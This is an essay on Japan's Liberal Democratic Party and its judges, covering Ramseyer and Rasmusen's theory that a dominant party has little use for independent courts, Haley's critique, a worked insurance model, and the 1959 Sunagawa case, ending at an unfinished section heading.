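# Dominant parties and weak courts: Japan's Liberal Democratic Party and its judges

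## Japan's courts and the party that governed them

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) is a conservative party that has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955. It is a standard example of a dominant party, one that wins real elections for decades and expects to keep winning. Over the same period, Japanese courts have rarely opposed the government, although the 1947 constitution protects judges in terms close to those of American law. In *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts*, the legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer (1994) argued that the two facts are linked, because politicians who feel sure of re-election have little reason to leave judges independent.

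Japan's constitution most clearly resembles American law in its clauses on pay and removal. In the government's English version, Japanese Law Translation's *The Constitution of Japan* (1946), Article 80 provides that a lower-court judge's pay "shall not be decreased" during the judge's term; the American wording is "shall not be diminished". Article 78 allows removal only by public impeachment or after a court has found a judge unfit in mind or body, and it bars the executive from disciplining judges. Article 76 is more explicit than anything in the American text: "All judges shall be independent in the exercise of their conscience." Article 81 also expressly empowers the Supreme Court to decide whether a law is constitutional. The large difference is in tenure, since American federal judges hold office for life, while Article 80 gives Japanese lower-court judges ten-year terms "with privilege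 of reappointment".

In *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?*, Ramseyer and the economist Eric Rasmusen (1999) describe judges who routinely carry out the LDP's policy preferences in politically sensitive cases. Their main critic, the law professor John O. Haley, rates Japanese judges among the most politically independent in the world in *The Japanese Judiciary*. Yet Haley too calls the courts "cautiously conservative", and Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2005), in *The Case for Managed Judges*, understand him to accept that most politically sensitive cases came out the LDP's way. They disagree mostly about the cause, and their dispute concerns a small part of what courts do, since most Japanese lawsuits, like most American ones, are about things like traffic accidents and unpaid debts.

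### The party's hold on office

Two conservative parties merged to form the LDP in 1955, and it governed without a break until 1993, when a faction walked out and the party lost its majority. For most of those 38 years, its leaders had good reason to expect to stay in power. The Socialists, their largest rival, had led only one government, a short-lived one formed in 1947. Ramseyer and Rasmusen describe the opposition as split into several parties, most of them far to the left of the typical voter.

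The electoral system helped keep the opposition split. Most districts for the lower house elected between three and five members, and each voter voted for one candidate. A small party could therefore win the last seat with a modest share of the vote and survive for decades without merging with similar parties or moving toward the center. The LDP, which was big enough to elect two or three members from the same district, benefited from facing several weak opponents instead of one strong one.

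Ramseyer and Rasmusen (1997), in *Judicial Independence in Civil Law Regimes*, judge that the party was likely but not certain to stay in power, as its defeat in 1993 showed. Ramseyer's argument depends on what politicians expected, because they had to decide how to treat the courts before they knew how long they would hold power.

### The courts

Japan has one national court system, and its prefectures have no courts of their own. The figures here are Haley's, from about 2003. At the lowest level were 438 summary courts, which handle small civil claims and minor crimes. Most of their judges are former court clerks or retired judges and prosecutors, and they are outside the regular judicial career. Above them were 50 district courts, which hold most of the important trials, and 50 family courts, which handle divorce, inheritance and young offenders. Eight high courts hear appeals. About 2,000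 career judges, including assistant judges, staffed the district, family and high courts. Many of them sat in small local branch offices, which often have one judge or none permanently assigned.

In the lower courts, a single judge decides simpler cases and a panel of three decides more serious ones. Outvoted judges do not publish dissents, so outsiders cannot tell which members of a panel wanted to rule against the government. This makes it harder to trace what happened to those judges afterward.

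The Supreme Court has fifteen justices. The cabinet chooses the Chief Justice, whom the emperor formally appoints, and appoints the other fourteen directly. Justices must be at least 40, but cabinets have nearly always picked people in their sixties. The last 20 justices named up to 1990 were 64 on average, by Ramseyer and Rasmusen's count. Since justices must retire at 70, a typical one serves about six years. Voters review each new justice at the next general election for the lower house and can dismiss one by majority vote, though they have never come close to doing so. The constitution provides for a second review after ten more years, but hardly any justices stay long enough to face it. Haley finds that only four of 123 served ten years or more.

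Because justices are appointed late in their careers, they also turn over quickly. Junichiro Koizumi, who became prime minister in 2001, appointed eight of the fifteen justices within two years, while an American president may wait a whole term for a single vacancy.

### A lower-court judge's career

Japan recruits its judges young, whereas American presidents choose federal judges from among experienced lawyers whose views and habits are known. Future Japanese judges, prosecutors and practicing lawyers all train at the Legal Training and Research Institute, a national school under the Supreme Court. For many years only 1 to 3 percent of candidates passed its entrance examination, and most future judges failed it several times before passing. Judges who joined the courts between 1961 and 1965 and stayed until 1990 were on average nearly 29 when they began.

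A graduate who wants to become a judge applies to the Supreme Court. The court's General Secretariat, an administrative office run by career judges, draws up a list of the applicants it has selected, and the cabinet appoints judges from that list. The recruit serves ten years as an assistant judge, who as a rule may not decide a case alone, and then a series of ten-year terms as a full judge until retirement at 65 or somewhat earlier. At the end of each term the judge's name must appear on a new list, and it almost always does. Haley found that 53 of 71 judges who started in 1970 were still on the bench 26 years later. He knows of only two judges in the postwar period whom the Secretariat refused to renew, though a few others may have resigned because they expected a refusal.

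About every three years the Secretariat moves each judge to a new post, often at the other end of the country. The official reason is to keep the quality of justice even nationwide, according to a paper on Japan's safeguards against corruption published by UNAFEI, a United Nations training institute for criminal-justice officials in Tokyo. The paper adds that the transfers stop judges from forming local ties.

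Keiichi Konagamitsu had what Ramseyer and Rasmusen call a moderately successful career. He was born in 1936 in Fukuoka, in southern Japan, and studied at Kyoto University, second in rank only to the University of Tokyo. Judging from his age, he failed the institute's entrance examination five times. He finished his training in 1965 and went to the district court in Okayama, a provincial city. At three-year intervals, the Secretariat moved him to the Tokyo District Court, to provincial Niigata, and back to Tokyo. At 42 he returned to Fukuoka, where he spent most of the rest of his career, apart from a few years teaching at the institute. He was chief judge of the Fukuoka District Court for 18 months and retired in 2001, at 65.

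It is hard to tell from this record alone what his superiors thought of him at each stage. Three years in Niigata may have been a mild setback or simply his turn. A judge's career can be interpreted only by comparing it with others. Katsuya Onishi, who also went to Kyoto University, began at the Kyoto District Court in 1953 and entered the Secretariat five years later. He returned to it three times, the last time as its head, and reached the Supreme Court in 1991. Masakazu Kuwamori started in the same year as Onishi, but in a branch office in Yamaguchi. He moved through ten more posts, including six years heading another branch office, before he ended as a chief judge in Tokushima and left to become a notary. Ramseyer and Rasmusen, who compare the two careers, call Onishi exceptional and Kuwamori typical.

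### The posts judges want

Most judges want to be in Tokyo, where the national government, the main companies and the Supreme Court are. Tokyo also has the best universities and the schools that prepare children for them, so many judges whom the Secretariat sends to the provinces leave their families behind. Osaka is the usual second choice. Judges also value posts with administrative duties, including supervising other judges in a local court, serving as a chief judge, spending a few years at the Ministry of Justice and, above all, working in the Secretariat. They mildly prefer district and high courts to family courts. They try to avoid branch offices, and a slow career may also include time in a summary court.

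Ramseyer and Rasmusen based this ranking on conversations with Japanese observers and on a comparison of 25 judges who rose to the Supreme Court or a high court presidency with the 55 judges who began in 1965 and were still serving in 1990.

| Average share of career spent in | 25 most successful judges | 55 judges who began in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 52% | 23% |
| Osaka | 14% | 7% |
| The Secretariat | 17% | 0.7% |
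| Branch offices | 4% | 15% |

The rows overlap because the Secretariat is in Tokyo, and it is somewhat circular to judge which posts are good from the careers of people who did well. Still, the gap is wide, and it fits what the observers said. Even the stars spent some time in branch offices, one of them nearly a fifth of a career, so a single branch posting doesn't indicate disgrace. A long stay or a string of such postings is the usual sign of a stalled career.

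The Secretariat began sorting judges with their first posting. In 1968 it assigned 55 percent of its new judges from Kyoto University, 33 percent of those from the University of Tokyo, and 7 percent of the rest to the Tokyo District Court. According to Ramseyer and Rasmusen, judges who began there went on to better posts and faster raises than their other qualifications would predict. The Secretariat seems to have identified its most promising recruits from the little it knew about them and then continued to favor them, and nothing about that pattern is political.

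The Supreme Court also sets each judge's step on the pay scale, under the *Act on the Compensation of Judges* (1948, Japanese Law Translation). The Secretariat decides how fast each judge moves up the scale. The current pay table for judges and prosecutors, *裁判官・検察官の報酬俸給表* (Courts of Japan, 2026), has twelve steps for assistant judges, from 276,300 to 459,000 yen a month. It has eight for full judges, from 546,000 to 1,224,000 yen, so a full judge on the top step earns more than twice as much as one on the bottom.

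In this career system, the constitution protects judges less than its text suggests. Article 80 forbids cutting a judge's pay but not delaying a raise for years. Article 78 forbids dismissal during a term but doesn't cover reappointment when the term ends. Japanese Law Translation's *Court Act* (1947) also forbids transferring judges against their will, though the office that proposes a transfer also prepares the list for the next term. One of the two judges whom the Secretariat declined to renew had refused a routine transfer for family reasons. American federal judges have little to gain or lose in pay, reappointment or transfers, because most stay in one court for life and their pay rises in step with other judges' pay.

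### From prime minister to judge

The formal chain of authority from the prime minister to a judge in a branch office in Yamaguchi has four steps. The prime minister's cabinet names the Chief Justice. Under the Court Act, the fifteen justices are jointly responsible for running the courts, with the Chief Justice in general supervision. The Chief Justice supervises the Secretary General, who directs the Secretariat. The Secretariat proposes appointments, assigns posts and decides on raises.

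All five Chief Justices appointed between 1983 and the early 2000s had worked in the Secretariat while they were lower-court judges, and three of them had led it. A Chief Justice with that background can find out how a particular judge is doing and knows what a posting to a given court would mean.

Any influence politicians have over judges' careers is slow and indirect. A prime minister can choose a Chief Justice when the office falls vacant but cannot dismiss one, and has no legal power to order the Secretariat to move a judge. The Chief Justice can hold back a promotion but cannot fire a judge. Ramseyer and Rasmusen, who call the result a system of "managed judges", concede all this but argue that a party with decades ahead of it could afford to be patient. Their case depends on politicians actually choosing the Chief Justice and the other justices. If politicians in practice accept whatever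 names senior judges give them, as Haley maintains, senior judges still manage the careers of those below them but may do so without political instructions.

The rest of the structure is weak evidence of political design. Haley points out that nearly every large organization in Japan, public or private, has a central personnel office that hires people young and rotates them through posts throughout their careers. The closest American equivalent he finds is the armed forces. Among the world's judiciaries, however, he believes only those of Japan and South Korea combine these features.

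### Two meanings of independence

Much of the disagreement between Haley and his opponents comes from using "independence" to mean two different things. Judicial independence, in the sense that Article 76 suggests, means that an individual judge can decide a case without reward or punishment from anyone in power. Institutional autonomy means that the court system as a whole chooses, posts and promotes its own people without outside interference, and a system that has it can still control its own judges tightly.

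Haley praises the political independence of Japanese judges, by which he means their freedom from politicians. He says openly that independence as Japan defines it does not free a judge from influence inside the judiciary, where seniors and peers mentor and monitor everyone. Article 81 of the Court Act provides that the power to supervise the courts must not affect or restrict a judge's power to decide cases, and according to the UNAFEI paper, even a senior judge may not interfere with a colleague's opinion. These rules forbid instructing a judge about a pending case, but they do much less to constrain a posting made two years after the judgment, for which the Secretariat needs only an ordinary administrative reason.

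The courts gained their autonomy through a reform during the American occupation. Before 1945 the Ministry of Justice controlled judges' appointments, assignments and promotions, and judges resented this, largely because the ministry also housed the prosecutors. The drafters of the new constitution gave these powers to the Supreme Court. Charles Kades, the American lawyer who led the drafting, worried that such a court "might develop into a judicial oligarchy". To prevent this, the constitution had the cabinet appoint all judges and let voters dismiss Supreme Court justices, though this did not fully satisfy Kades. Cabinet appointment, which Ramseyer and Rasmusen regard as the LDP's way into the courts, therefore began as a democratic check on judges.

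Ramseyer (2008), in *Predicting Court Outcomes through Political Preferences*, argues that Supreme Court justices in Japan are about as independent as their American counterparts, but that lower-court judges are not. A lower-court judge of 35 has ten more postings to come, which can be used to reward or punish him for his rulings. A Supreme Court justice in his sixties has a secure job until 70 and no further post to hope for, so if he sides with the government, it is probably because the cabinet appointed someone who already agreed with it.

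If a 35-year-old judge rules against the government and, because of that ruling, spends most of the next decade in branch offices while equally able colleagues go to Tokyo, that judge is not independent. But the postings alone would not show whether the Secretariat was acting for the LDP or conservative senior judges were enforcing their own idea of sound judging, as they might have done under any cabinet.

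## The theory: why a party sure of re-election might not want independent judges

Ramseyer's argument starts from an ordinary view of elected government. Voters elect politicians to deliver the policies they want. The politicians hire officials to collect taxes, inspect factories and issue permits, and voters blame the politicians if the officials do these things badly. Economists call such officials agents, meaning people who act for someone else and may have aims of their own. A politician who wants another term monitors these agents. Checking every tax audit would cost more than the mistakes it caught, so the monitoring is never complete, but a minister can discipline an official who keeps ignoring government policy.

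Ramseyer and Rasmusen point out that judges are agents in the same sense. In most countries politicians appoint judges, whose rulings help determine whether a policy takes effect. Yet in many democracies, politicians who supervise their officials closely leave judges alone, even when the judges block policies that won the last election. It is puzzling that politicians tolerate this and that voters re-elect those who do.

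In *Judges and Politicians*, Popova (2012) argues that constitutional protections do not adequately explain why politicians accept independent judges. According to Popova, American legal scholars tend to say that the constitution gives politicians no choice, since a judge with life tenure and protected pay has little to fear from a president. But Latin American governments have regularly forced supreme court justices to side with them or resign, although the justices' tenure was secure on paper. Politicians also write the rules that protect judges, so the rules themselves need explaining.

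In his 1994 paper, Ramseyer argued that politicians leave judges independent when they expect elections to continue but do not expect to win all of them. A party in this position will probably spend some years in opposition. If it uses the courts against its opponents now, they can do the same to it later, so it may prefer judges whom neither side controls. A party that expects to win every election does not have this worry. Restraint is also pointless if elections may soon end, because whoever holds power then will not have to fear going into opposition and may not show the same restraint. Ramseyer took the LDP as his example of a party that expected to keep winning, and imperial Japan as a place where politicians could not rely on elections continuing.

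The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg, whom Popova credits with the term, later called this kind of explanation political insurance. In this theory, a ruler accepts independent courts now so that they will offer protection after the ruler loses power. The premium is the drawback of having those courts while in office, chiefly that they block the ruler's policies.

### What a ruling party gains from independent judges

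Ramseyer and Rasmusen also consider two benefits that a party could enjoy while still in office. One is that independent judges can make a politician's promises more believable, an idea that goes back to a 1975 paper by the economist William Landes and the legal scholar Richard Posner. Suppose dairy farmers back a party in return for a law that keeps out foreign butter. If politicians can later change their minds and have compliant judges interpret the law so that it has no effect, the farmers will offer little support for it. They will offer more if judges keep enforcing the law as it was intended, because it will last longer. The argument depends on judges following the politicians who passed a law rather than those now in power. Ramseyer and Rasmusen note that empirical studies have tended not to find that judges do this.

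The LDP could make believable promises without help from judges. Senior politicians from safe districts ran the party and controlled its policies, and they received large amounts of money, some of it illegal. They expected to keep their positions for years, and a reputation for breaking promises would have put those positions at risk. An industry that made a deal with them could expect to find much the same people in charge a decade later. Long rule made this substitute for independent courts possible, since leaders who might be gone in two years could not have offered the same assurance.

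Courts can also alert politicians to misbehaving officials. In a 1984 paper, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared such warnings to fire alarms. Instead of inspecting every office, politicians can wait for people to complain, and a taxpayer who sues over an unfair assessment provides evidence along with the complaint. This fails if the tax office can pressure the judge, so politicians who rely on such lawsuits may want courts that are strictly independent of the bureaucracy, but the courts need not be independent of the cabinet. Ramseyer and Rasmusen think Japan had roughly this arrangement once the occupation reforms took judges' careers away from the Ministry of Justice.

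The LDP had its own way to learn of problems with officials, through its local organizations. In districts with several seats, it ran two or more candidates. They divided the party's supporters by building personal support groups, bringing public money to the district and helping residents who had trouble with officials, rather than by offering different policies. Someone with a complaint about a permit could take it to the local LDP member, who then learned what the officials were doing. Ramseyer and Rasmusen suggest, more speculatively, that because people in LDP districts could get help from their representatives, those who sued the government over substantial issues may have come disproportionately from districts that other parties held. If the courts were little use against officials, voters had one more reason to elect an LDP member who could help them.

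Ramseyer argued in 1994 that independent judges benefit a ruling party mainly by protecting it after it loses power. The LDP seemed to have little need of this protection because its opposition was weak and divided. Ramseyer and Rasmusen regard even its 1993 defeat as a surprise, which happened because factions inside the party took a fight over its future direction too far.

In this account, all three considerations suggest that the LDP had little use for independent judges. The prediction is therefore clear, but Japan alone cannot show which of the three matters. Ramseyer and Rasmusen would have preferred to compare many countries over time, but they studied one because nobody had collected the necessary data outside the United States.

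### When the protection is worth its price

An invented example shows how the insurance calculation works. A ruling party will lose the next election with probability *p*. If it loses, the new government will do damage worth *L* to its policies, supporters and leaders. Independent courts would prevent 40 percent of that damage. If the party wins, the same courts will cost it a premium of 10 by blocking things it wants to do. On average, independent courts are then worth having if

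0.4 × *p* × *L* > 10 × (1 − *p*)

The left side is the damage the party can expect the courts to prevent. The right side is the premium it can expect to pay, which includes the factor (1 − *p*) because the party pays only if it stays in office. With *L* = 100, the two sides are equal at *p* = 0.2. A party with a 10 percent chance of losing would expect to save 4 and pay 9, so it would do better with obedient judges. With *L* = 500, a party with only a 5 percent chance of losing would expect to save 10 and pay 9.5, so it would do slightly better with independent courts.

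| Damage if out of office (*L*) | Share the courts prevent | Premium | Courts are worth having if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 10 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 40% | 10 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 40% | 6 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 0.50 |

Independent courts can help a party while it governs by making its promises believable and giving it early warnings about officials. These benefits offset part of the premium. If they were worth 4 to a party, its net premium would fall from 10 to 6 (the row with a premium of 6), and it would accept independent courts at a 13 percent risk of defeat instead of 20 percent. The LDP already had both benefits from other sources, so independent courts offered it little to offset the disadvantage of being blocked.

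It is hard to judge how much independent courts would have hurt the LDP. A party with a firm majority in parliament can reverse many unwelcome rulings by passing a new statute, which limits the harm, but it cannot do this when a court holds that the constitution forbids a policy. The LDP therefore had most to fear from cases on whether Japan could have armed forces, or on election districts whose boundaries favored the party.

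Giving judges American-style security would have had another drawback, largely unrelated to politics. Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2007) observe in *Managed Courts under Unstable Political Environments* that politicians do not care who wins most lawsuits. Politicians want judges to decide quickly and predictably, because people who can foresee a ruling can settle without a trial and save the lawyers' fees. A personnel office can reward judges who work this way, whereas a judge whose post and pay never change has no such incentive. Any party, of the left or the right, might keep a central personnel office for this reason. On this view, the insurance theory needs to explain why politicians did not shield judges from the political use of such an office, rather than why the Secretariat exists.

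### How bad it would be to lose

Most work on the insurance theory has concentrated on how likely a ruler is to lose office, but the size of the loss matters too. In the example, a 25 percent chance of losing 100 and a 5 percent chance of losing 500 both give an expected loss of 25, of which the courts would save 10. *Replication Data for The Demand for Insurance* (Epperly and Zeng 2024) and the article it accompanies therefore define the demand for insurance as the probability of losing power multiplied by the severity of the loss. People insure against losses that are both large and plausible, so a homeowner on a hilltop does not buy flood insurance, however much the house is worth.

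Epperly and Zeng estimate the probability from how many seats the opposition holds and how united it is. They measure severity by the share of a country's postwar leaders who, after leaving office, were imprisoned, went into exile or were killed by a successor. In data on 85 democracies from 1960 to 2006, courts tended to be more independent when the combined measure was higher. The cause could run the other way, because independent courts may themselves prevent governments from punishing former leaders. To address this, they use oil production, which helps governments stay in office, and the fate of former leaders in neighboring countries. The association holds up, but it remains open to doubt because oil wealth may affect courts in ways unrelated to elections. They also treat the premium as the same everywhere because they have no way to measure it.

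There is some direct evidence that independent courts protect people who have lost power. In *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Non-Democracies*, Epperly (2012) compared what happened to national leaders after they left office between 1960 and 2000. Leaders in countries with more independent courts were more likely to escape punishment, regardless of the country's wealth or the length of its democratic history.

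A Socialist government with a majority might have undone much of what the LDP cared about. Even a small chance of defeat could then have justified some insurance, as in the row of the table with *L* = 500. The LDP's confidence about the next election therefore shows that it had no use for independent courts only if the chance of defeat was very small, or if any government likely to replace it would have been fairly moderate.

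The party's leaders also faced personal risks. Bribery scandals brought down several prominent LDP politicians before the party lost power. A politician who might stand trial while the party still governs has reasons to care about judges that the calculation about re-election leaves out, although it isn't obvious whether they would want independent judges or obedient ones.

### Why the next government would spare the courts

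An insurance company has to pay a valid claim, but nothing similar forces the party that wins the next election to leave the courts independent. If it can subdue them as soon as it takes office, its predecessor gets no protection from having kept them independent. In the example, the share of the damage that courts prevent would fall from 40 percent toward zero. If they prevented only 10 percent, a party with *L* = 100 would gain nothing from independent courts unless its chance of defeat exceeded 50 percent. If they prevented none, it would gain nothing however likely its defeat.

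In Japan, a new government with a parliamentary majority could pass statutes to counter the courts' rulings, and it might fill most of the Supreme Court within a few years because justices serve such short terms. Leaving judges alone would therefore have given rather weak protection even to an LDP that expected to lose power, unless it had some reason to think that its successor would leave them alone too.

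Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, argues that when the same parties compete repeatedly, each has an interest in keeping the courts independent as long as the other does too. A party that subdues the judges must expect its rival to do the same when the rival takes power. In Stephenson's formal model, this arrangement lasts only if elections are competitive enough, the courts' doctrine is moderate, and the parties are risk-averse and willing to look ahead. He reports a preliminary empirical test that supports these predictions.

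Extending the invented figures shows roughly how such a bargain works. Suppose two parties each have an even chance of winning every election, and *L* = 100. If both leave the courts alone, each saves 40 in a term out of office and gives up 10 in a term in office, an average gain of 15 per term. The party now in power could avoid giving up 10 this term by subduing the courts, but its rival would then do the same, and both would lose the average gain of 15 in every later term. Restraint is the better choice as long as the party values each coming term at more than 40 percent of the one before it.

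If one party wins 95 percent of the time, the bargain lets it avoid a loss of 40 in one term out of twenty, but it gives up 10 in each of the other nineteen. That is an average net loss of 7.5 per term, so the bargain isn't worthwhile however patient the party is. The weaker party would gladly keep to it, since it spends nearly all its time in opposition, but the dominant party controls the judges and has no reason to give up that control.

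Raising *L* to 500 does less to change the dominant party's decision than the simple insurance calculation suggests. The party's average gain from mutual restraint is now half a point per term, while subduing the courts saves it 10 points at once. To choose restraint, it would have to value each coming term at more than 95 percent of the one before, which is a lot of patience to expect of politicians. Risk aversion lowers that threshold, because a risk-averse party gives a rare disaster more weight than its average loss would justify. People do the same when they pay more for home insurance than they can expect to get back.

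The bargain also requires moderate doctrine. With these figures, if judges blocked so much that the premium rose above 40, even two evenly matched parties would be better off without independent courts. The bargain would also break down if the courts regularly favored one party, because the other would be blocked in office and get little protection in opposition.

Rasmusen and Ramseyer (2001) also use the theory of repeated games in *When are Judges and Bureaucrats Left Independent?* They call the result an "alternating-parties" explanation and apply it to Japan in the 1920s, Japan from 1950 to 1990, and American federal judges.

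### Does competition always help the courts?

Popova finds that politicians in many new democracies lack the patience this theory requires. They cannot be sure that the next election will be held on the same terms, or at all, so they care mostly about the present. A government in danger of losing can use obedient judges to keep a rival off the ballot, close an opposition newspaper or prosecute the opposition's financial backers. Popova concludes that in such countries weak governments need obedient courts more than strong governments do, and that closer competition makes judges less independent.

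Epperly reaches the opposite conclusion. In 15 years of data on 27 formerly communist countries, more competition went with more independent courts, and the link was stronger where the government was not democratic. Davis (2024), in *The “Case” for Independent Courts*, also argues that autocrats tolerate independent courts more when they think they are more likely to lose office. Epperly and Popova may disagree partly because they measure different things. Epperly uses national ratings of judicial independence, while Popova is interested in how lower courts decide ordinary cases in which the government has a strong interest. A government could strengthen its constitutional court while still pressing district judges for friendly rulings.

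Popova's argument about new democracies does not directly apply to Japan, which was a stable democracy by the time the LDP's long rule was under way. Popova accepts that in established democracies competition encourages restraint, and that strong governments there may sometimes impose their wishes on judges. But a related objection does apply to Japan. Most insurance theories concern constitutional review by high courts, whose rulings bind future governments, while Ramseyer's argument about Japan is largely about lower-court judges. In countries with codified law, such as Japan, a district court's ruling formally settles little beyond the case itself, so it offers a party less protection in the future. The best reply is probably that many things a defeated politician fears, such as a prosecution for bribery, begin in an ordinary trial court.

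### How long rule makes judges easier to control

A party that wants obedient judges may not be able to get them. In their account of Japan, Ramseyer and Rasmusen also argue that the longer a party expects to govern, the more easily it can control the courts.

This is clearest in the choice of Supreme Court justices. American presidents like to appoint fairly young justices, because the other party may soon be making the appointments and a justice of 50 can outlast several presidents. But people sometimes change their views during 20 or more years on the bench. LDP leaders expected to fill the next vacancy as well, so, as Ramseyer and Rasmusen explain, they could choose people in their sixties, who would retire before their opinions had much time to shift. Such short terms would have been dangerous for a party less sure of its future, since its opponents might soon replace the whole court.

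Lower-court judges join the bench too young for anyone to know what they will believe at 50, so influence over them has to come later, through postings and raises. Ramseyer and Rasmusen think this slow influence was enough for the LDP, but it would have been nearly useless to a government that expected to last three years.

Judges also have reason to think about the next government when a change seems likely. Popova describes work by the political scientist Gretchen Helmke on Argentina, where Supreme Court justices were more willing to rule against governments that were on their way out. Helmke argues that the justices feared punishment from the next government and wanted to distance themselves from the current one. Popova doubts that this extends to lower courts, because a district judge cannot tell whether colleagues are also about to defy the government, and a judge who does so alone may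 be the only one to suffer for it.

Ramseyer and Rasmusen apply similar reasoning to a managed judiciary after the ruling party loses power. If judges think the old party will soon return, they will rule much as before. If the new party looks likely to stay, some judges will start to rule as it would like, but others may refuse because they owe their careers to the old party and share its views. Judges did not face this situation during most of the LDP's long rule. A judge who joined the bench in 1960 and expected to retire in the 1990s had no reason to try to please another party, because none looked likely to take power.

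Long rule can also affect who becomes a judge. A conservative graduate of the national training institute might look forward to a judicial career under the LDP, while a left-wing one who foresaw decades of poor postings could become a practicing lawyer instead. Ramseyer and Rasmusen expect people who share the ruling party's views to be more likely to become judges. The personnel office would then have fewer judges to discipline, and many rulings that suit the government would come from judges who agree with it.

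On this account, a prime minister may never need to interfere. Ramseyer and Rasmusen compare him to an English lord whose good butler knows what his master wants and does it before being asked. Control could then work without leaving any trace, which makes the theory harder to refute, because a prime minister who has no need to interfere looks just like one who has no power to. Ramseyer and Rasmusen reply that the prime minister had real power to choose the Chief Justice, so one who never used pressure was more likely satisfied than helpless. That is a reasonable guess, but it is not evidence that judges were carrying out his wishes.

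Long rule in Japan strengthens both the wish to control judges and the ability to do so, which makes the two hard to separate. They are also hard to separate in the United States, where both are weaker. The two main parties alternate in power, which gives each a motive for restraint. Power is also often divided between them, which makes it difficult to overturn rulings by statute or interfere with judges' careers. American judges may be independent because politicians prefer it, as the insurance theory holds, or because politicians can do little to control them.

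The idea that dissenters stay away from the courts is also hard to reconcile with the fact that several hundred Japanese judges belonged to the Young Jurists League (YJL), a left-leaning lawyers' association, during the 1960s, when the LDP had already governed for some years. They may not have expected the LDP to stay in power so long, or may not have believed their politics would affect their careers.

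## Case records: judges who ruled against the government, 1959 to 1973

The complaint that Japanese judges are punished for ruling against the government is about 25 years older than Ramseyer's theory. Ramseyer and Rasmusen (1999), in *Skewed Incentives*, trace it to the late 1960s, when left-wing critics began to say that judges had been sent to dull provincial posts because of their politics. The critics relied on a few episodes. The most famous concerned Article 9 of the constitution, which bans "land, sea, and air forces, as well as other war potential". LDP governments interpreted the ban as covering only offensive forces, and on that basis they maintained the Self-Defense Forces, a modern military in all but name. The Socialists and Communists rejected this interpretation and had enough support to stop the LDP from amending the article. The legality of Japan's defense policy therefore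 depended on whether judges accepted the LDP's interpretation.

### Sunagawa: a few meters inside an American base

On July 8, 1957, demonstrators entered the American air base at Tachikawa, in western Tokyo, while protesting a land survey for the base's expansion. Prosecutors charged seven of them with trespassing between 2.3 and 4.5 meters inside the boundary, according to a much later judgment on the Courts of Japan website. The charge, under a special law protecting American bases, carried a maximum penalty of a year in prison or a fine of 2,000 yen. The case is known as Sunagawa, after the town where it happened.

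Three judges of the Tokyo District Court, with Akio Date presiding, acquitted all seven on March 30, 1959. They reasoned that Japan, by allowing American troops to stay for its own defense, was maintaining the "war potential" that Article 9 forbids. They concluded that the bases were therefore entitled to no more protection than ordinary citizens, and that a law giving the bases more violated the constitution's guarantee of due process.

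The government appealed to the Supreme Court, skipping the Tokyo High Court. Only one earlier case had taken that route, according to Japan Press Weekly, a newspaper linked to the Communist Party. On December 16 all fifteen justices voted to reverse the acquittals, though ten added their own opinions. They held that Article 9 did not prevent Japan from relying on another country's forces. They also held that a treaty of such political importance was a matter for the cabinet and parliament unless it was plainly unconstitutional. The district court, bound by this ruling, convicted the seven in 1961 and fined each 2,000 yen.

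### Chief Justice Tanaka and the American embassy

Martin's *U.S. Interference in Japanese Constitutional Case* describes how the historian Shoji Niihara found a telegram about the case in the US National Archives in April 2008. A journalist found a letter there in 2011, and the legal scholar Reiko Fukawa obtained another in 2013 through a US freedom-of-information request. All three came from Douglas MacArthur II, the American ambassador in 1959 and a nephew of the general who had overseen the occupation.

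The Japan Times' *U.S. coerced court in '59 base case* (2008) reported that the ambassador met Foreign Minister Aiichiro Fujiyama on March 31, the day after the acquittals and before a cabinet meeting, and pressed him to take the case straight to the Supreme Court. Fukawa and two colleagues later published Japanese Foreign Ministry records showing that the two men discussed the ruling again on April 1 and 2. Prosecutors filed the direct appeal on April 3.

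The ambassador and his deputy also talked privately with Kotaro Tanaka, the Chief Justice, who was to preside over the appeal. In April, Tanaka told the ambassador that the case had priority but that a decision would take at least several months once deliberations began. In late July, at the house of a mutual friend, he told the deputy that he expected a decision in December. He hoped for "substantial unanimity" and wanted to avoid minority opinions that might "unsettle" the public. In early November, after the hearings had ended, he described how his colleagues were approaching the case, some on procedural grounds, some on legal grounds and some on constitutional grounds. The ambassador got the impression that Tanaka expected the court to overrule Date. He also reported that Tanaka called it "quite improper" for Date to have ruled on the constitutional question at all.

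The American government had a large stake in the outcome because it was renegotiating its security treaty with Japan. The two countries signed the new version on January 19, 1960, five weeks after the ruling. But the word "coerced" in the newspaper's headline is too strong. The ambassador pressed the foreign minister for a kind of appeal that the Japanese government was legally entitled to make. In the passages that Japanese courts later examined, Tanaka gives the Americans information, but nobody asks him for a particular result.

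On June 17, 2014, former defendants and a relative of one who had died asked for a retrial, arguing that a court led by Tanaka could not have been impartial. Two days later, the Asahi Shimbun discussed the doubts about the old ruling in an editorial, *The Supreme Court and the US Military* (2014). The Tokyo District Court refused the request in March 2016 because it did not think the documents cast reasonable doubt on Tanaka's impartiality. The Tokyo High Court refused it in November 2017, holding that even if the Supreme Court had been biased, criminal procedure gave the trial court no power to drop the charges on that ground. The Supreme Court ended the matter in July 2018.

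Two of the defendants and the heir of a third then sued the state for damages and a published apology. The Tokyo District Court dismissed the suit in January 2024. On appeal, the High Court threw out a claim for the return of the fines and rejected the rest. It called Tanaka's remarks inappropriate because they could make people doubt that the court was fair. But it found that they had not affected the fairness of the trial, partly because anyone who had read the published grounds of appeal could have guessed how the justices were divided. It also held that the claim for damages came too late.

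The two courts disagreed about the November letter. The District Court accepted that Tanaka had probably criticized Date's ruling. The High Court doubted it, reasoning that an ambassador who had heard such a remark would have known how the case would end and would not have written about an "impression".

Both courts were deciding whether the defendants had received a fair trial, which is a narrower question than judicial independence, and they gave weight to the fact that the United States was not a party to the case. Tanaka, as Chief Justice, discussed an undecided case with officials of a government that badly wanted to win it. That is serious evidence against him, but weaker evidence of control by the LDP. Neither the party nor the embassy appears to have had any hold over him, since he had been Chief Justice since 1950, before the LDP existed, and was close to retirement.

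The three judges who had acquitted the demonstrators kept their posts. The youngest, Ichiro Miyamoto, had finished his training only three years before the case and resigned in 1962 to practice law. Haley thinks senior judges could have encouraged him to go, but he knows of no evidence that they did. It isn't certain that Miyamoto voted for acquittal.

### The strike rulings and a new Chief Justice

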